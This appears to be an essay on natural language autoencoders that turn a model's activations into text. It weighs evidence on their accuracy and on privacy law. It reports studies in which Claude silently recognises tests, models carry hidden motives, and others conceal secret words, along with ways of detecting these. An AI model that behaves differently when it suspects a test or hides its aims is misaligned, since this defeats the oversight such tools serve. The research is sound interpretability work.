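Suppose, with invented figures, that a region is active in 70% of tasks that involve fear and 35% of tasks that do not, and that one task in five involves fear. Before the scan, the odds that a task involves fear are 1 to 4. The region is twice as likely to be active if the task involves fear, so seeing it active raises the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. If the region were active in only 7% of the other tasks, it would be ten times as likely to be active if the task involved fear, and the same scan would raise the probability to 71%.

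A description of an activation is evidence of the same kind. Its strength depends on how often the verbalizer mentions a suspected test when the model represents one, compared with when the model does not. Neuroscientists can estimate the equivalent ratio by frightening volunteers and asking how they felt. Researchers cannot directly observe what a model suspects, so they have had to use indirect methods.

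### Signs that Claude recognised tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a description for each of 50 random tokens from every Claude Opus 4.6 response. Another model checked the descriptions for signs that Claude recognised a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model 97% of the time.

According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations in the study, and in 7 of those, Claude never mentioned a test in its own text.

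Ordinary conversations differ from a coding benchmark in many ways besides not being tests, so real coding sessions inside Anthropic are a fairer comparison. The method flagged 2 of 50 such sessions, or 4%, which makes a flag 6.5 times as likely on the benchmark. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so the ratio could be as low as 2. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the activations probably did contain the idea of a test, but only because it was the topic.

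The percentages also depend on the counting rule, which flags a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. Fifty transcripts produce 2,500 descriptions, and eight mentions in eight different transcripts would be enough to produce the 16% rate for the test of destructive coding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude believed anything.

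They also tried to change whether Claude believed it was being tested. They took the difference between its activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to Claude's activations during six evaluations raised the rate of flagged transcripts in all six, and subtracting it lowered the rate in all six. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

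These results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to something inside the model. Šekrst and Geld doubt that it has to be a belief, because a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The ratio of 6.5 therefore concerns whether a conversation is a test. A privacy interest in unspoken thoughts would depend on the ratio for whether the model thinks the conversation is a test, which nobody has measured.

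Researchers had deliberately given the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive, so the auditing game had a known answer. Anthropic reports that auditing agents using descriptions discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without descriptions discovered it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the same documents about scoring biases and could have mentioned those biases without finding anything in the activation. Results from a later layer count against this explanation. Verbalizers for that layer often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them, and earlier research had also failed to find that idea in later layers. If the verbalizer were only repeating what it had learned from the documents,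 the choice of layer should have mattered less.

### Accurate enough to identify, but often false

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. A judge model given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. A judge that could also see the original text checked each claim in the descriptions. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the model.

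In one case, the original text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two end somewhat like the real surname, which may have helped the reconstructor.

The figure of 76% to 93% comes from a judge that compared claims with the text, so it is not an error rate for claims about the model's state. The judge might have marked a correct statement about the model's unspoken suspicion as unsupported. For example, some descriptions of early Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a native Russian speaker, which had little support in the user's English messages. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data that explained why the model would represent the user that way. Those descriptions apparently reported the model's state correctly, even if the user was not a native Russian speaker.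 Invented names and quotations are still errors, because they are claims about the text.

Further training does not reliably reduce false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

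In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested whether reconstructing a model's activations requires true descriptions. They trained one autoencoder starting from ordinary summaries of the text and a second starting from false statements. The second explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the first, although a judge found 99.3% of the second one's claims implausible. Even in the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning to 7.6% at the end.

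This is partly because the false statements usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 67% of the variance. A high score may therefore show little more than the verbalizer's ability to identify where the text stopped.

Training removes some irrelevant material. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning because it did not help distinguish one activation from another. This gives some protection against a verbalizer that attributes the same opinion to every model state, but not against false claims that vary with the text.

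These experiments used a model with about 7 billion parameters, and larger models do better. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. Anthropic reads descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

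*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two abilities that a reconstruction score combines: identifying which activation a description belongs to, and telling a true description of that activation from a false one. Denamganaï used a released reconstructor to test which of two descriptions produced numbers closer to the real activation. The correct description came closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Compared with versions containing a single false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it came closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

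Replacing the description with one from another conversation increased the reconstruction's angular error by about 24 degrees. Changing one claim increased it by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to the description's wording than to whether its claims were true. Denamganaï tested only one small model and only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Results for claims about plans or suspicions might be better or worse.

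Šekrst and Geld explain why training allows this. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry" to locate the activation, in which case it would give the same result if the description said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class. The claim about the decision is what matters for privacy, and training may never have tested it.

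### What a reader could learn from the text alone

A description can also be true but contain nothing private if anyone could have written it after reading the conversation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two older methods for "privileged" information, which requires access to a model's internals. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the model to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

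For comparison, the same model received the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of question.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the text from the activations, and answered the questions from the recovered text. This did about as well as LIT on most question types. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. In a further experiment, they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often answered from its own knowledge.

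A tie with the text-only baseline means that these questions cannot show whether the methods read a model's state. The same doubt applies to natural language autoencoders. Denamganaï cites a study by Audrey Anurin, who concluded that they largely summarise the input and rely heavily on invented quotations. One model's reconstructor could still use another model's descriptions, though less well. This would be expected if the descriptions were mostly about the text, which both models had in common.

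Two studies from autumn 2026 give better evidence that such descriptions report at least some of the model's state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. The model received either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The model apparently represented facts about the writers that it could not report when asked.

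However, a better reader could have found the facts in those descriptions without examining the model's internals. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. The facts were also about the people who wrote the texts, so any privacy interest was theirs.

The other study, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), removed the text as a possible source. It used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues ran the altered and original models on the same text, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The descriptions contained the secret word for most of the altered models.

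The most informative activations came before the user's message, where the text was always identical and gave no clue to the word. The verbalizer could not have learned the word in training either, because researchers had built it from the original model. The result is therefore hard to explain by summarising or prior knowledge, and it is the clearest evidence that a verbalizer can extract something a model conceals. Still, a secret word is much simpler than an intention, and the method needs an unaltered version of the model for comparison.

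Bazzani and Mossing also cite a less encouraging result from Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a reader with only the transcript. An engineer who wants to know why the server model asked about another copy of the backups may learn little more from a description than from the conversation.

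### Feature labels and people's reports about themselves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions generally agreed with the features that sparse autoencoders extract. This agreement supports the descriptions only if the labels on those features are reliable. Šekrst and Geld note that testing a label by its predictions cannot show whether it names what the feature represents or something that tends to occur with it.

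For example, a feature labelled "deleting files" might really respond to any action that is hard to undo. The label would predict the feature's activity well in conversations about servers, where most such actions are deletions, but badly in conversations about bank transfers. A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. If labels for its features score as well as those for a trained model, the score mainly reflects patterns in the text.

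Changing a feature is a stronger test of its label than predicting the feature's activity. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found that a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, a prediction based on it would probably have been wrong too. But this analysis takes a lot of work for each prompt, so a company is unlikely to do it for every line in a log.

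People's accounts of their own minds can be unreliable too. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld discuss, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the pictures before asking for the explanation. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. These explanations sounded much like explanations of real choices, and the researchers knew they were wrong only because the original choices had been recorded.

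Such reports are not always invented. When Rebouillat and colleagues repeated the experiment with a brain-computer interface, people combined internal evidence about their decision with the misleading feedback. The feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Verbalizers may similarly rely on the activation where it is clear and on plausible guesses where it is not. If so, their mistakes would be hardest to notice when the activation is least informative, because the English is equally fluent in both cases.

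Psychologists also distinguish people's reports of what they were attending to from their explanations of why they acted. Ericsson and Simon argued that explanations are less reliable evidence because they require additional inference. By this reasoning, the description "the model is representing a test" deserves more trust than "the model asked about a copy because it suspected a test".

### Keeping the text the same and changing the state

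To separate reading from guessing, researchers need two internal states that produce the same text. Denamganaï proposes steering a model, which means adding numbers to its activations to change its state, while leaving the transcript unchanged. For the server model, the test could work as follows:

1. Researchers process the message about backups and the model's reply twice. In one run, they steer the model towards treating the request as a test.
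2. They confirm the change without using the verbalizer, for instance by letting the model continue from each state and comparing what it does.
3. The verbalizer describes an activation from each run, without any indication of which is which.
4. A judge matches the descriptions to the runs. Someone with only the transcript would be right half the time.

A judge guessing at random would get at least 60 out of 100 such pairs right only about 3% of the time. The steering experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not meet this standard. The steered model wrote new responses, so the descriptions may have reflected differences in the text.

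The design needs two more controls. To rule out the explanation that Šekrst and Geld suggest, researchers should include runs in which the request seems artificial but the model does not treat it as a test. If the verbalizer mentions a test in these runs too, it is not detecting the model's suspicion. To rule out prior knowledge, they should use a verbalizer built from a model that never learned the fact, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did with the secret words.

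Passing this test would show that the verbalizer can read states that researchers create, which may be stronger or simpler than those that arise naturally. Denamganaï also warns that steered activations may differ from any in the verbalizer's training data, so a failure would not be conclusive either. Models trained to have a hidden aim are closer to the natural case, but keeping their transcripts the same is harder.

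Checking claims against the text to improve accuracy also carries a risk. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded a verbalizer for true claims and penalised it for false ones during a short final stage of training, which made its claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek and colleagues note that such supervision could also steer descriptions away from information that only the activation contains. A company could end up with a verbalizer that summarises the text very accurately but reveals nothing about the model.

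### Whether California's exclusion would apply

California's definition of neural data excludes inferences from nonneural information. A description of a model's state that someone could have written from the transcript alone seems to be the AI equivalent of such an inference.

The wording of the exclusion does not support that comparison, though, because the exclusion depends on how a company obtained the information, not on how else it could have obtained it. An EEG recording that shows only that someone has closed their eyes is still neural data, even if a camera could have shown the same thing. A verbalizer's sentence comes from an activation, so the exclusion would not apply merely because the sentence summarizes the conversation.

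A company would have a better argument about the parts of a description that the verbalizer added from its own knowledge, learned mostly from text, because those parts do not come from measuring the model in any useful sense. But the company would struggle to identify those parts, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

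A law could instead exclude whatever a reader could recover from the transcript, but it would then have to specify the reader. Qwen3-8B often could not identify an author's native language from an essay, while Opus 4.8 usually did much better. Information could therefore lose its protection when a company released a better model. California's focus on the source avoids this problem, although it sometimes protects sentences that reveal nothing new.

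Recoverability is more useful for deciding how much a rule would achieve. If descriptions mostly repeat the conversation, they mainly expose users, and protecting the conversation would prevent most of that exposure. A separate rule for descriptions would matter for content that isn't in the conversation, such as a secret word or an unspoken suspicion. The available studies show that descriptions can contain such content, but not how much of it they contain in ordinary use.

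### False descriptions

On the epistemic account, a completely false description misrepresents a model without reducing its privacy. But most real descriptions are at least partly true. If the Opus 4.6 verbalizer is right about themes much more often than about details, a single sentence could both reduce the model's privacy and misrepresent it. Suppose it produces the description that the server model suspects a test because the employee's name is invented. If the suspicion is real but the reason is made up, the model has lost some privacy about the suspicion, and the engineers have a false belief about its cause.

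It is harder to say whether a lucky guess reduces the model's privacy. Suppose a verbalizer describes the model as suspecting a test whenever a message sounds stilted, and on one occasion the model does suspect one. An engineer who reads the description now believes something true, but would have believed it even if the model had suspected nothing. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point using Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. If the model loses privacy only when someone else gains knowledge, the engineer's belief does not reduce its privacy.

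That conclusion is plausible for a private guess. If a neighbour guesses correctly that someone is pregnant, most people would not call the guess itself an invasion of privacy. The conclusion is less plausible if the neighbour tells the whole street, because people then know the secret whether or not anyone had good evidence for it. A company would be in a similar position if it circulated a description to its staff that was correct only by luck.

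If a model had a privacy interest, running a verbalizer on it out of idle curiosity could be objectionable even if the resulting description were inaccurate. Similarly, looking through a bedroom window can be an intrusion even if the observer learns nothing.

Loss of privacy and misrepresentation need different remedies. Deleting a true description, or restricting who can read it, limits the damage to privacy. A false description needs correcting, and deleting it may make the correction harder if staff have already acted on it. Horiuchi's rule for people allows for both, because its duties apply to a claim about someone's mind whether or not the claim is true.

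A model would have difficulty correcting a false description of itself, however, because engineers might not believe its denial. The best evidence against the description might come from steering the model or examining more of its activations. If the model had a privacy interest, disproving the description could therefore require a further intrusion. Engineers could reduce that intrusion by checking the model's behaviour first, and by examining only the activations that bear on the disputed claim.
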